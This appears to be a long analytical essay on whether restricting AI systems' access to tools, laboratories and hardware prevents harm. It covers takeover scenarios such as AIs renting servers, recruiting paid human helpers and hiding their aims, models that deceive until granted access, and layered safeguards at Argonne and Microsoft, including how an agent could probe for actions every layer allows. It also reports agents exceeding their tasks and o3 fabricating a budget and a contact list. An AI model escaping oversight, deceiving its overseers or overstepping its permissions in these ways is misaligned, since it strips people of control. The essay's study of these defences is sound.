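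No one is known to have detonated a nuclear weapon without authority. It is hard to tell how much the locks contributed to this, because guards and two-person rules protected the same weapons. If Blair is right, the worst failure occurred because the Air Force itself left a lock open.

Nuclear weapons are also unusually easy to lock, because they are unused nearly all the time. A laboratory robot or a water pump has to run every day, so any lock that slows it down is a daily burden on its owner.

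### Licences for dangerous pathogens

Laboratories that study dangerous microbes are a closer match, because their work requires regular access to the microbes. In 1995 a microbiologist in Ohio, Larry Wayne Harris, ordered plague bacteria by post from a repository in Maryland. Prosecutors had to charge him with fraud, because possessing the bacteria was legal. Congress responded in 1996 by requiring laboratories to register before they shipped or received certain pathogens and toxins. After letters containing anthrax killed five people in 2001, Congress extended the rules to anyone who possesses or uses the listed agents and required security checks on the people who handle them. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture register laboratories, inspect them and can suspend their work.

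Regulators have withdrawn access even from important institutions. In 2019 the CDC halted work on listed agents at the Army's main biodefence laboratory, at Fort Detrick in Maryland, partly because of problems with how it decontaminated waste water. The laboratory resumed full work the following year. This is one of the strongest examples in the case for limits, because a regulator withdrew access from part of the military and the military complied.

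Most of the failures involved people who had authorized access. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at Fort Detrick who worked on anthrax vaccines, had sent the 2001 anthrax letters. Ivins died before trial, and a National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, he was the kind of insider Nadella has in mind, and he used access he had through his job.

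Other failures were accidents. In 2015 the Pentagon discovered that an Army laboratory in Utah had been sending live anthrax to dozens of other laboratories for years, believing the spores were dead. A year earlier, government scientists had found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom near Washington. By international agreement only two laboratories in the world may keep the virus, but a licence couldn't control vials that nobody knew about.

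Licensing also becomes weaker when people can make a controlled item themselves. In 2018 Canadian researchers published their reconstruction of horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA bought commercially. Controls on stored samples would not have prevented this, which is why Shevlane's example of screening DNA orders matters. Carlsmith calls humanity's record with high-containment laboratories and nuclear facilities, taken together, "very far from comforting".

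### When a system outgrows its limits

Locks and licences restrain people, whose abilities don't change much from year to year, whereas AI systems keep improving. In Carlsmith's example, if Bob the contractor became a better hacker, he might get into the bank account without his employer knowing. If he became better at avoiding detection, the threat of punishment would deter him less. Security and monitoring therefore have to improve as fast as the AI systems they restrain, or limits that once held may fail.

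Careful owners might give an AI more access only as it proves reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to be normal practice. They imagine a robot sent to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it stole them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with something important.

That works for a robot that can't hide its faults, but not for an AI that behaves well only until it has the access it wants. Carlsmith adds that even catching such a system in a lie may not solve the problem, because training that penalises lying may teach it to avoid only the lies that people can detect. A drop in visible failures could therefore mean that a system has become either safer or better at hiding them.

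Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but they regard it as an engineering problem. Developers can look for deception by examining a model's internals and by using other AI systems, and the defences around dangerous tools remain in place if both methods fail. They also doubt that AI will become much more capable than people assisted by AI. In particular, they predict that it won't be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. One test of AI persuasion asked people to donate a £20 bonus to charity, and the gatekeeper in Yudkowsky's box game had only $20 to lose. Both are weak evidence about whether a guard would open a dangerous laboratory.

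Drexler answers that a system that does one bounded job and then stops has no motive to seek power it could only use later. Carlsmith agrees that short-term aims would make an AI safer, but expects people to want systems with long-term aims, such as running a factory or a company.

These replies defend some limits better than others. The motor controllers at Berkeley limit an agent in the same way however well it has behaved. But a manager who widens an agent's permissions after six months of good work is relying on evidence that a deceptive agent could also produce. Nadella's advice avoids this problem if companies set a model's permissions by what its job needs, but not if they widen them because the model has a good record.

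The physicist Anthony Aguirre accepts that no limit would hold against a sufficiently capable system and concludes that nobody should build one. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues that the danger comes from combining high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. Systems that lack one of the three could still be very useful and would remain under human control. He proposes that governments prevent the full combination by capping the computing power that anyone may use to train or run an AI, partly through security features built into the chips. Developers of systems with all three would also face strict liability, meaning they would pay for any harm even if they had not been careless. Aguirre thinks the caps are enforceable because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips.

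Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that this bottleneck would hold. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a later essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they note that stopping the spread of nuclear weapons took a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. That effort could be enforced only because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. By contrast, the techniques for building AI are widely known, and open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones.

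Advanced chips are scarce too, so the comparison with uranium is closer than Kapoor and Narayanan allow. But better training methods can produce the same ability with fewer chips, and Kapoor and Narayanan warn that one such breakthrough could defeat the whole scheme. They prefer to guard the later steps towards an attack by screening DNA orders and tracking dangerous materials. Those checks apply whichever model an attacker uses, including one its developer can no longer withdraw.

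## The case that official access is not what decides the matter

Permission settings, licences and screening all depend on somebody deciding whether an AI may use a tool. Some writers think that decision matters much less than it seems to. An AI could have people do the physical work, or take money and computers that no one gave it. People could also hand control to AI through thousands of sensible-looking choices that no one has a strong reason to refuse. If these writers are right, denying an AI access to a laboratory's robots might not make the laboratory's owner any safer.

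### Alice's hands

In the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that may talk to only one person, Alice, through whom its owners hope to get miraculous new technology. Because the AI is helping her build what no human could build alone, Alice will have to do many things she doesn't fully understand. They write that she is, in effect, the AI's arms and legs.

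Alice follows the AI's instructions because that is her job, though people often take the story to be about manipulation. Yudkowsky and Soares do think a clever enough AI could persuade a suspicious guard, but it doesn't have to persuade Alice. An AI whose instructions nobody followed would be "safe but useless", so choosing a more strong-willed Alice doesn't help.

The example depends on Alice understanding so little that she can't check the plan before she acts on it, unlike the engineers who tested Claude's route for Perseverance. But she faces the same limits as anyone else. If she works in a laboratory, she must follow the rules on listed pathogens, and a supplier can turn down her order whether she or the AI wrote it. The example is strongest for a new technology that no regulator has listed and no colleague would recognise.

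In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that a superintelligence might not need robots, only "a couple of assistants with access to a biolab". They don't say there what the assistants would make. The AI could find helpers by paying, blackmailing, tricking or simply asking people, much as crime bosses have run their empires from prison. But an AI might have to start with strangers, unlike a crime boss, who usually has a gang before going to prison.

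### Strangers who helped

AI systems have already got strangers to do things, though the clearest cases are staged experiments in which the AI had a lot of human help. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* describes one from June 2025, when 23 people came to a San Francisco park for an interactive story written by a group of AI agents. The agents had hoped for 100. The organisers had told them to stop looking for a venue and pick a park, and a volunteer hosted the event. One of the agents, OpenAI's o3, made up a budget and a list of 93 contacts, and the group spent four days trying to find the list.

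In another experiment by the same group, agents signed up 13 volunteers to clean parks. AI Digest's *Adopt a park and get it cleaned!*, a summary written by Claude, reports that the agents' formal requests for human helpers got no replies. People came after finding the project on social media or reading the agents' articles about litter. They could see that AI agents were running it, and at least one liked it for that reason, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether an AI could recruit people in secret.

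An AI agent called Gaskell organised a party in Manchester in 2026 and invited a Guardian journalist. The journalist judged that Gaskell was not "independently capable of throwing a party" (quoted in Carrigan, 2026, *The rapid rise of social gatherings conceived and enacted by LLMs*).

Yudkowsky and Soares mention two cases that were not staged. In one, a language model caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that did not exist. In the other, OpenAI switched off GPT-4o, a model known for flattering its users, and so many users demanded it back that some of the company's researchers were surprised. The models had no plan in either case, so these events show how readily people respond to AI, but not whether an AI could steer them towards a goal it had chosen. A lawsuit covered in Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* makes the so far unproven allegation that ChatGPT fed a North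 Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then wrote her a plan for murdering him.

Paying people may be simpler than persuading them. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people for odd jobs. By the platform's own count, more than 776,000 people had signed up by July (JURIST, *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, 2026). *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined the 303 jobs publicly listed on 20 February. A third came through channels meant for software. The median pay was $25, and the jobs had attracted 50,953 applications.

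Little work seems to have followed. Only 37 jobs were marked "completed", and 35 of those listed no hired worker. One of the researchers followed an Instagram page for a small job and sent proof, but the poster never accepted the application or paid. Workers could do more than nine in ten of the jobs remotely, so the site offered less physical reach than its name suggests.

The workers also had no reliable way to tell who was employing them, and somebody who gets $25 for delivering a parcel has little reason to ask what it is for. The site labelled 300 of the 303 posters as human, including every one that had used the software channels. Mehta and Deshkumar couldn't always tell either, because a person can use those channels too. JURIST notes that an agent on the site usually works for a company or a developer. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that an agent gains all the physical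 abilities of the people it hires, while responsibility spreads along the chain from user to agent to worker.

But the marketplace's owner could screen the jobs. Mehta and Deshkumar tested seven simple rules, which flagged 52 of the 303 jobs as suspicious, with one false alarm. They wrote the rules after sorting the same jobs by hand, so the rules would probably do worse on new ones. The site had no such screening at the time.

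### Money, servers and property

An AI that hires people needs money and somewhere to run where its owner can't switch it off. Holden Karnofsky, who had earlier proposed building AI that only gives answers, describes how it might get both in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on the blog Cold Takes. Karnofsky asks readers to assume that AIs want to overthrow humanity and will cooperate to do it, and leaves why they would to other posts. The AIs in the example are no cleverer than people, and each can do whatever a person could do remotely from a computer.

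Their advantage is in numbers. Karnofsky supposes that training the first such system takes 10^30 calculations, and that running one copy takes 10^14 calculations a second. The computing power used for training would then be enough for

10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds of work,

which is about 300 million years. Whoever built the system could run some 300 million copies for a year, equal to about 6% of the world's working-age population. The result depends heavily on the two costs. If each copy took ten times as much computing power to run, there would be 30 million.

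Karnofsky agrees that people could make things harder for the AIs by unplugging the servers. The AIs would therefore want an "AI headquarters", meaning property where they could operate safely. They could earn money from research or share trading, and recruit human allies to rent servers and buildings. Since the property would officially belong to people, the authorities might struggle to detect it. The AIs could also stay on a company's own servers and pretend to do useful work. Karnofsky doesn't think keeping AI scarce would remove the danger, because a single AI that broke into enough servers could make money and pay for more copies of itself.

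Much of this depends on the opening assumption. If the copies don't share an aim, or if some of them report the others, their number matters much less. Human allies also leave records such as leases, bank transfers and electricity bills, which investigators already use to find criminals' property.

AI agents can already break into some company systems. In October 2026, agents run by the security startup Cathedral got into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports Anthropic's reply that the agents had reached only a limited set of systems and that it had shut off their access the same day. Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026) adds that Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security, and said the intrusion had not compromised its models' weights, its source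 code or users' conversations with Claude. Unlike the models in the test incidents that Axios reported, Cathedral's agents broke in because people set them to do it. Running a hidden business would also take much more than reading a company's records.

### Delegation without a decision

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a loss of control in which AIs don't have to steal anything or plot together. They think economies and governments serve people fairly well both because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because these institutions can't run without human work. A government that needs taxpayers and soldiers can't neglect them forever, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that even abhorrent systems have eventually collapsed when they failed to meet basic needs. If AI does the work, that protection disappears,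 and a state that lives on taxes from AI profits has little reason to represent its citizens.

Each step towards this can be sensible. A company might let an AI choose its suppliers because the AI chooses better, and later let it make investments because competitors already let theirs. Kulveit and colleagues, like Gwern, expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to fall behind. According to JURIST, the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen warned forty years ago that a company could one day have no people left in it without anyone noticing, because its products and paperwork would look the same.

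Kulveit and colleagues also expect people to stop investing in skills that AI is about to take over. This weakens the case for limits, because an owner who withdraws an AI's access needs somebody else to do the job. If a waterworks has had no human operators for ten years, its manager may be able to switch the AI off but not keep the water running without it.

People might notice the trend and pass laws against it. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies that gain from replacing people will use their growing wealth to influence the law and public opinion. They add that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of their scenario and a similar one, observes that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is also hard to test, because the early steps look just like ordinary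 automation.

This argument fits tools in daily use better than rare and dangerous ones. Managers can gradually let an AI take over a warehouse without ever deciding to, but that can't happen with anthrax, because the licensing rules give somebody the chance to refuse.

### What an AI would need to outlast people

An AI that got rid of people would still need electricity, spare parts and new chips, all of which depend on human workers today. The forum essay *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that an AI that wanted to rule a world without people would first need machines that could run and rebuild themselves. If so, withholding robots and factories matters a great deal.

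The essay suggests that building these machines might take around a year, with chip factories as the main difficulty, and that the machines would have to grow into something comparable to the whole world economy. People would probably see such a project and attack it before it was finished. Until then, the AI would depend on a few data centres, which people could bomb, sabotage or cut off from power. The essay gives no calculation for its one-year guess, which looks short because people usually need several years to build one advanced chip factory. If the project took longer, people would have more time to notice it.

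*Stuxnet, not Skynet*, a 2023 post predicting that AI will defeat humanity, concedes that automating the economy would be harder than killing people. One commenter replies that this concession makes the case for regulating how people use AI rather than how intelligent it is. The commenter says the AI can never reach the last step in defeating humanity if people really keep control of robot factories, killer drones and plants that could make viruses.

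That argument works well for an AI that intends to outlast us. But an AI with no interest in its own survival could do terrible harm without any robots, and the essay on infrastructure accepts that an AI could also rule without them by enslaving people. A shortage of robots would also do little to prevent gradual disempowerment, because people could still do the physical work.

### Advice, secrecy and biology

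The disagreement depends partly on how far people will act on an AI's advice. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, had participants decide on a donation after talking to a chatbot, after talking to another person, or without advice. They found the chatbots more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donations didn't differ between the groups. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) found a larger effect on pension investments. Participants who revised their portfolios typically made about half the change the AI recommended, along with other changes of their own.

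Both results suggest that people don't simply do what an AI tells them. But the participants had their own views about charity and money to weigh against the advice, whereas Alice has nothing to weigh against instructions for a technology she can't understand. An AI also wouldn't need to persuade the average person. If only one person in 10,000 would do a strange and possibly harmful job for pay, a site with 776,000 workers would still have about 78 such people.

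It is also unclear how long an AI could hide what it was building. A rented server or an odd errand is easy to miss, but a chip factory would be harder to hide because it needs builders, specialised suppliers and a great deal of power. Karnofsky's headquarters is therefore more plausible as a place to run software than as the start of a secret industry. The infrastructure essay describes an AI first taking over a country through people it controls and then building underground, but acknowledges that hiding the result could be difficult.

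The simpler answer in *Stuxnet, not Skynet* is that the AI would need to hide only its purpose. Companies and armies would install the robots openly because the robots were profitable or a rival had them. If so, watching for secret factories won't help much, and the important question is whether the owners can keep control of the robots they have bought.

New biology might make the factories unnecessary. Living cells copy themselves from cheap materials, so an AI that could design organisms to do industrial work might need little more than the assistants and laboratory that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. The essay on robotic infrastructure allows for this exception and for nanotechnology, meaning microscopic machines that copy themselves, though it notes that many people think such machines unlikely. It also says that an AI couldn't move its own computations into living organisms, so an AI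 that took the biological route would still need chips and electricity.

A pathogen could kill people but couldn't do their work, so an AI that wanted to survive would need organisms that could replace much of industry. Those would be far harder to make than a pathogen. An AI that didn't care about surviving, or a person who wanted to start an epidemic, would need only the pathogen. Restricting access to robots would do little to stop either of them, and checks on laboratories and DNA orders matter much more.

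## How a limit on a tool is built, and how it fails

Checks on laboratories and DNA orders protect people only if they stop bad requests. Research facilities have had to work out early how to enforce such limits, because language models already operate some of their instruments. Du and colleagues, who run agents at Argonne's X-ray source, describe their practice in enough detail to trace one request through the layers of protection.

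The request comes from a session at a nanoprobe, an instrument that builds an image by scanning a sample point by point with a very narrow X-ray beam. A scientist had overview images of a patterned device crossed by a diagonal boundary, and asked the agent for a fine scan around the boundary's centre. The agent found the boundary in the images, fitted a straight line to it, calculated the centre as roughly x = 1000, y = −2624, and requested the scan in one tool call.

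Du and colleagues recommend several layers of protection between the call and the motor. These would still be in place if the agent had miscalculated the centre or had read a file containing somebody else's instructions.

### From the call to the motor

The simplest layer is a short list of permitted commands, which applies the least-privilege rule that Narayanan and Kapoor favour. The nanoprobe agent could request a coarse or fine scan at a given position. It didn't need separate commands to move each motor, open the shutter and read the detector, because the tool's code could carry out those steps in a fixed order. The agent picked the routine and filled in the numbers, so it had few ways to combine the steps harmfully.

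Running Python code was a much broader permission than the others on that agent's list, because code can do anything the computer's account allows. Du and colleagues therefore want agent-written code to run under an account with few rights and to reach only the files and network services the job needs.

Another layer separates permission to read from permission to write, since reading a motor's position can't move the motor. Du and colleagues recommend a gateway, a program between the agent's computer and the instrument's control system. It lets the agent read a named set of values and change only the few its job requires. The agent can't widen these permissions by rewriting its own code or opening a second connection, because every connection must pass through the gateway.

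Some services behind a tool require a credential, such as a password. Du and colleagues want the tool to keep the credential wherever possible and log in for the agent, so that the agent never sees it and can't reveal it or try it on another system. The agent can still ask the tool for anything the password gives access to, so keeping an administrator's password in the tool gives little protection.

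Agents often get credentials simply because the computer they run on holds them. In *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, Goel (2026) ran an agent ten times in each of four risky set-ups and found that it went beyond its task in 40% to 100% of runs, depending on the set-up. In both set-ups that reached 100%, the agent could access secrets. Simple safeguards, such as removing the secrets, substantially reduced the problem. Goel designed the set-ups to show the risks, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often agents go beyond their tasks in ordinary use.

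The bounds on travel, speed and exposure can be set in firmware, the software built into a device. Firmware can also contain interlocks, which block dangerous combinations of machine states regardless of the command. If the agent had placed the boundary's centre outside the permitted range, the controller would have blocked the move. Where firmware can't enforce a bound, Du and colleagues want ordinary tested code in the tool to enforce it. These bounds have to allow every legitimate experiment, so they protect the instrument better than the sample. An exposure that does not harm steel, for example, may ruin a protein crystal.

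Two commands that are each safe alone can also cause harm when combined, for example if a scientist moves the stage by hand during the agent's scan. A shared lock prevents this by letting only one user move the instrument at a time. The lock should record who holds it, expire if the holder crashes, and let a human operator take it over.

Some Argonne beamlines get much of this protection from the Bluesky Queue Server, a program that runs experiments one at a time. An agent can read values during a scan, but the server refuses any command to change something because the scan is using the only slot. The protection covers only commands sent through the server, so a person or a second program can bypass it by commanding the motor directly. Argonne's accelerator, which supplies every beamline, has no such queue. Du and colleagues expect to need a way to settle conflicts between agents there as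 more of them run at once.

Logs come last, and they record requests without blocking them. They show who made a request, which tool and values it used, what happened, who held the lock, and whether an operator stepped in, so people can trace a mistake and withdraw access. Du and colleagues insist that an agent's own claim that it finished a job, or that somebody approved it, can't replace these records.

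### Which layers need the model's cooperation

Argonne also gives its agents written procedures, called skills, for jobs such as focusing the instrument. A skill can include an instruction to check the exposure before every scan, but the model may skip the check. The other layers differ because separate code or hardware applies them.

| Layer | Does it need the model's cooperation? | How it can fail |
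|---|---|---|
| Written instructions and skills | Yes | The model misreads or ignores them |
| Short list of commands | No, if the agent has no other route to the instrument | One command is too broad |
| Separate read and write rights | No | Staff open too many values to change |
| Credentials kept in the tool | No | The credential opens more than the job needs |
| Bounds in firmware | No | The bound is wrong or too generous |
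| Shared lock | No | A command arrives by another path |
| Logs | No, if the agent can't edit them | Nobody reads them in time |

If the model decides when to ask for human approval, the limit depends on the model's cooperation. To avoid that, the program running the agent must pause it until a person approves. One of Argonne's tool servers moves hardware as soon as a call arrives, and its developers left approval to whichever program runs the agent. Du and colleagues warn that a program without an approval step "will actuate hardware without review". Even with that step, tired people may approve requests without reading them.

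Microsoft has tried this approach on a larger scale. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 20 agents that help run the network linking hundreds of data centres. The agents can read information about network devices but can't change them directly. To get a change made, an agent passes the job to a "playbook", a fixed sequence of steps that engineers have written and tested in advance. Permissions narrow in five stages: the whole platform, a tool, a function, the values in a request, and the circumstances. For example, a permission might apply only during an incident and to no more than ten devices.

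Over eight months, the system recorded no unauthorised changes. It detected 47 attempts to gain extra privileges and blocked them all. Malik and colleagues found that agents regularly tried to use tools outside their permitted set because the models hallucinated abilities. The checks took 3.2 milliseconds on average, so Gwern's argument about slow human approval is no reason for Microsoft to remove them.

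The record is encouraging, but it comes from Microsoft's own staff and can't include attempts that nobody detected. It also counts only unauthorised changes, so the count would still be zero if an agent caused an outage by asking for a permitted playbook at the wrong moment.

### Why older permission schemes fit agents badly

*Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) traces the problem to the assumption, held throughout sixty years of computer security, that trusted code would fix in advance which requests a program could make. Agents break this assumption because they decide what to request while they work.

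An agent's plan may therefore require permissions that its task does not. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, give the example of an agent preparing a report. It could process approved records on its own computer, or send a larger set of records to an outside analysis service. The second plan might require every permission it includes, even though the user never needed the records to be sent away. At the nanoprobe, the agent found the boundary in existing images. A plan that began with a new coarse scan would have needed permission to expose the sample again.

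Text from outside can also change what an agent does. Zhou and Zhang want systems to separate information from authority. If the user has approved Alice as a recipient, an agent may use a staff directory to find her address, but a request in a document to copy in Bob can't make him an approved recipient. Similarly, a logbook note that a sample can take more X-rays might be useful to the nanoprobe agent, but it shouldn't raise the exposure limit.

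Harmless permissions can add up to a harmful effect. Suppose a spot on the sample can take 10 seconds of beam, and the firmware limits each scan to 4 seconds there. Three permitted scans would deliver 12 seconds and damage it. Zhou and Zhang describe the same problem in shopping. A user wants one item, and an agent passes the job to two other agents. Each may buy one item, so together they can buy two without either exceeding its limit.

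Retries cause similar trouble. If a scan request times out, the agent may send it again without knowing the first scan ran. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) warns that agents can use one approval several times when they retry, change plans or restart after a crash. The system has to store the count of uses outside the conversation the model reads, because a restart can cut that conversation short or replay it.

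A restriction may also be lost when a permission passes between systems. For example, a user permits an agent to send one summary to Alice, but the agent's credential grants a general permission to send mail. The mail server would deliver the summary to Bob even though it checks the credential correctly. Similarly, permission to scan one spot once can become a general permission to scan.

### Authorising effects

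Wei and Xiong's remedy is to authorise effects as well as commands. An effect is a consequence, such as reading a file, showing data to someone, spending money or moving a machine. The user's permission, or *grant*, lists the effects allowed for one task. Each tool call has an *effect contract*, an idea they take from Zhou and Zhang, which lists everything the call could cause. If G is the set of effects in the grant and E(c) is the set in the contract for call c, the system allows the call only when

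E(c) ⊆ G,

meaning that every effect of the call is also in the grant. If a call has no contract, the system refuses it.

A grant for the nanoprobe might allow the agent to read the overview images, move the stage within a small rectangle and expose one spot for up to 10 seconds in total. If the agent requests a fine scan that needs 4 seconds, the system reserves 4 of the 10 before the scan starts. It checks the limit and reserves the time in one step so that two agents can't claim the same seconds. A second scan brings the total to 8. The system refuses a third because it would bring the total to 12, even though the command is the same one it has already allowed twice. If a scan's outcome is unknown, its seconds stay reserved until somebody finds out what happened.

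Wei and Xiong prove that no effect outside the grant can occur if every contract lists all the effects its call can have and every effect passes a checkpoint that applies the rule. The proof takes only a few lines because these conditions assume most of the result, and Wei and Xiong acknowledge that the conditions are hard to meet. Contracts for outside services have to be assembled from documentation and observed behavior, so they may be wrong. A single service without a checkpoint could allow effects outside the grant. Wei and Xiong cite a 2026 survey of 7,973 live MCP servers in which about 40% offered tools without requiring a login. The overhead might also make the system impractical for ordinary use, and they have not yet measured one in operation.

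They class physical movements as irreversible and would require a person's fresh approval before allowing them. A nanoprobe scan can involve hundreds of small movements, so in practice one approval would have to cover a whole scan.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea in *Intent Contracts*, with mixed results. They took away a strong model's tools and let it only state the intended action, with a supporting quotation from the user. A smaller, trusted model then decided how much of this the user had authorised and wrote the command. On 96 ambiguous requests to manage computer systems, this produced unauthorised actions in 10 cases, the same number as when the small model only reviewed the strong model's commands. With no reviewer, there were 15 such cases.

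The arrangement did help when the strong model added work nobody had requested. The small model could carry out the authorised part and leave the rest, so it completed the user's task in 27 of 30 runs, compared with 16 for a reviewer that could only accept or reject whole commands.

The unauthorised actions persisted because the small model couldn't see the computer system, so it couldn't tell which objects the user meant. The agent at Berkeley made a similar mistake when it matched a control to the wrong device. Effect contracts would have the same weakness if the grant were vague. Even if a contract correctly states that a call moves motor 7, it doesn't help a scientist who meant motor 8 unless the grant names the motor.

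### The arithmetic of layers

Since every layer sometimes fails, engineers use several. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the usual calculation, which multiplies the layers' miss rates together. If three layers each miss 1 harmful action in 100, the chance that all three miss the same one is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001,

or 1 in a million. This is correct only if the layers fail independently.

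Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much the benefit of combining safeguards depends on their failing independently. Ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten would all fail once in ten billion times if their failures were independent. If they always failed in the same circumstances, they would all fail one time in ten, so nine of them would add nothing.

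Real systems fall between these extremes. Engineers call a shared breakdown a common-cause failure. The nuclear industry has led the study of these failures since the 1970s, according to Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*. At the nanoprobe, someone might type the wrong exposure limit into a settings file that the tool, the gateway and the motor controller all read. All three layers would then allow the same harmful scan.

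A standard way to allow for this is the beta factor, the fraction of a layer's failures that come from a cause it shares with the others. Suppose it is a tenth. Each layer's miss rate of 0.01 then divides into 0.001 from the shared cause and 0.009 from causes of its own. The chance that all three layers miss is about

0.001 + (0.009 × 0.009 × 0.009) ≈ 0.001,

or 1 in 1,000, which is a thousand times worse than the first answer. Almost all of the remaining risk comes from the shared cause, so a fourth layer with the same weakness would barely change the result. Cutting the shared fraction from a tenth to a hundredth would improve it to about 1 in 10,000.

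*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how often checks on agents fail together, using 560 proposed actions that the checks should have blocked. One check was a set of fixed rules that looked for patterns in an action's text, and the others were AI models acting as judges. The rules missed 13.4% of the harmful actions and one judge missed 10.5%. The share that both missed was 1.3%, close to the roughly 1.4% expected if they failed independently.

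Two AI judges did much worse together than they would have if their errors were independent. Each missed 10.5%, which predicts a joint rate of 1.1%, but both missed 5.2%. When one failed, the other failed about half the time. Yang couldn't establish how much of this came from similar blind spots and how much from some actions being hard to judge. Either way, a second AI judge added less protection than its own score suggested. The problem may get worse, since *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites evidence that different models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable.

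This is a reason to combine different kinds of layer, such as firmware bounds, fixed rules and an AI judge. But nobody in Yang's test adapted their actions to get past the checks, and on one unfamiliar set of cases the rules alone missed 52.9%. An agent trying to cause harm could learn from each refusal and look for an action that every layer allows. Multiplying average miss rates is a poor way to estimate how long that search would take.

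### Wise experiments and willing owners

A request can pass every layer and still be a bad idea. The nanoprobe's controller would accept a fine scan of the wrong feature, or a pointless one that used up the only sample, if the positions and exposure were within bounds. Du and colleagues acknowledge that reliable execution doesn't guarantee that the agent chose the right operation, and they leave the scientific aim to the scientist. Effect contracts still require judgement, because somebody has to decide which effects to permit.

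These limits also don't bind the people who control them. *Osprey* (Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc, 2025) describes the software behind an assistant at Berkeley's Advanced Light Source. The assistant needs human approval for every step that controls the accelerator, but operators can change the approval settings with a short typed command while the software is running. This is convenient for skilled staff, but it means the approval rule restrains the assistant and not the operator. Limits set in firmware take more effort to change, but an owner can still order the change unless a regulator or insurer objects.

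Dung and Mai list unwillingness to pay for safety among the causes that could defeat several safeguards at once. A manager behind schedule could widen the command list, turn off approval and remove the lock on the same afternoon. The layers calculation leaves this out if engineers measure each layer's failure rate only while it is switched on. If there is a 1 in 100 chance that the owner has turned off all three layers when a harmful action arrives, the chance that the action gets through is at least 1 in 100, however well the layers work when switched on.

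## Software tools: what agents were allowed to do from 2023 to 2026

Users sometimes switch off the limits on software agents. By June 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, started a quarter of their interactive sessions with permission prompts disabled, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Software also provides the longest record of evidence on the claim that AI will be given access to tools by default. Companies have been connecting language models to outside services since early 2023, and some have published figures on what users did with the access.

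### From plugins to personal agents

On 23 March 2023 OpenAI announced plugins for ChatGPT, which let the chatbot use outside services such as Expedia, Slack and the grocery company Instacart. The programmer Simon Willison wrote in *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) that the feature might launch a thousand start-ups or make them obsolete.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* gives the company's reasons for introducing plugins. Users had been asking for them, and a language model's knowledge is limited to its training data. Plugins would supply information "too recent, too personal, or too specific" for that data, and would let the model take limited actions when a user asked. OpenAI added that many developers were already trying similar ideas. That point could excuse almost any new grant of access, and it leaves out the many ChatGPT users who couldn't program.

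OpenAI released ChatGPT plugins cautiously, starting with a small group from a waiting list. Its own browsing plugin could read web pages but not submit forms, and its code-running plugin had no internet connection. Testers had found that plugins without safeguards could send fraudulent emails, among other things, and OpenAI cited their findings as a reason to go slowly. On 12 May it announced that all ChatGPT Plus subscribers would get browsing and more than 70 plugins over the following week, according to Digital Trends' *These 2 new ChatGPT features are about to change everything* (2023).

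Outside developers could give models more access than OpenAI had. Stephen Wolfram's *Build a New Plugin in under a Minute…* showed how to make a plugin that let a model on OpenAI's servers access the user's own computer.

OpenAI closed plugins to new conversations on 19 March 2024, according to a notice on its forum, *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI was moving people to customised chatbots called GPTs, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said plugins lacked "product market fit". The closure wasn't a safety measure, and GPTs could call outside services too. By October 2026 OpenAI was offering plugins again. Its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe new ones, open to every ChatGPT plan, that search a user's iCloud mail and change calendar events.

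Some users gave OpenAI's models tools without waiting for the company to do it. On 30 March 2023, a week after the plugins announcement, the developer Toran Bruce Richards published AutoGPT, a free program that ran GPT-4 in a loop. The user typed a goal, and the model broke it into steps, searched the web, saved files and ran code. AutoGPT asked for approval before each step unless the user turned on its "continuous mode", which its instructions warned against. It often got stuck repeating the same steps, which probably prevented more harm than the approval step did.

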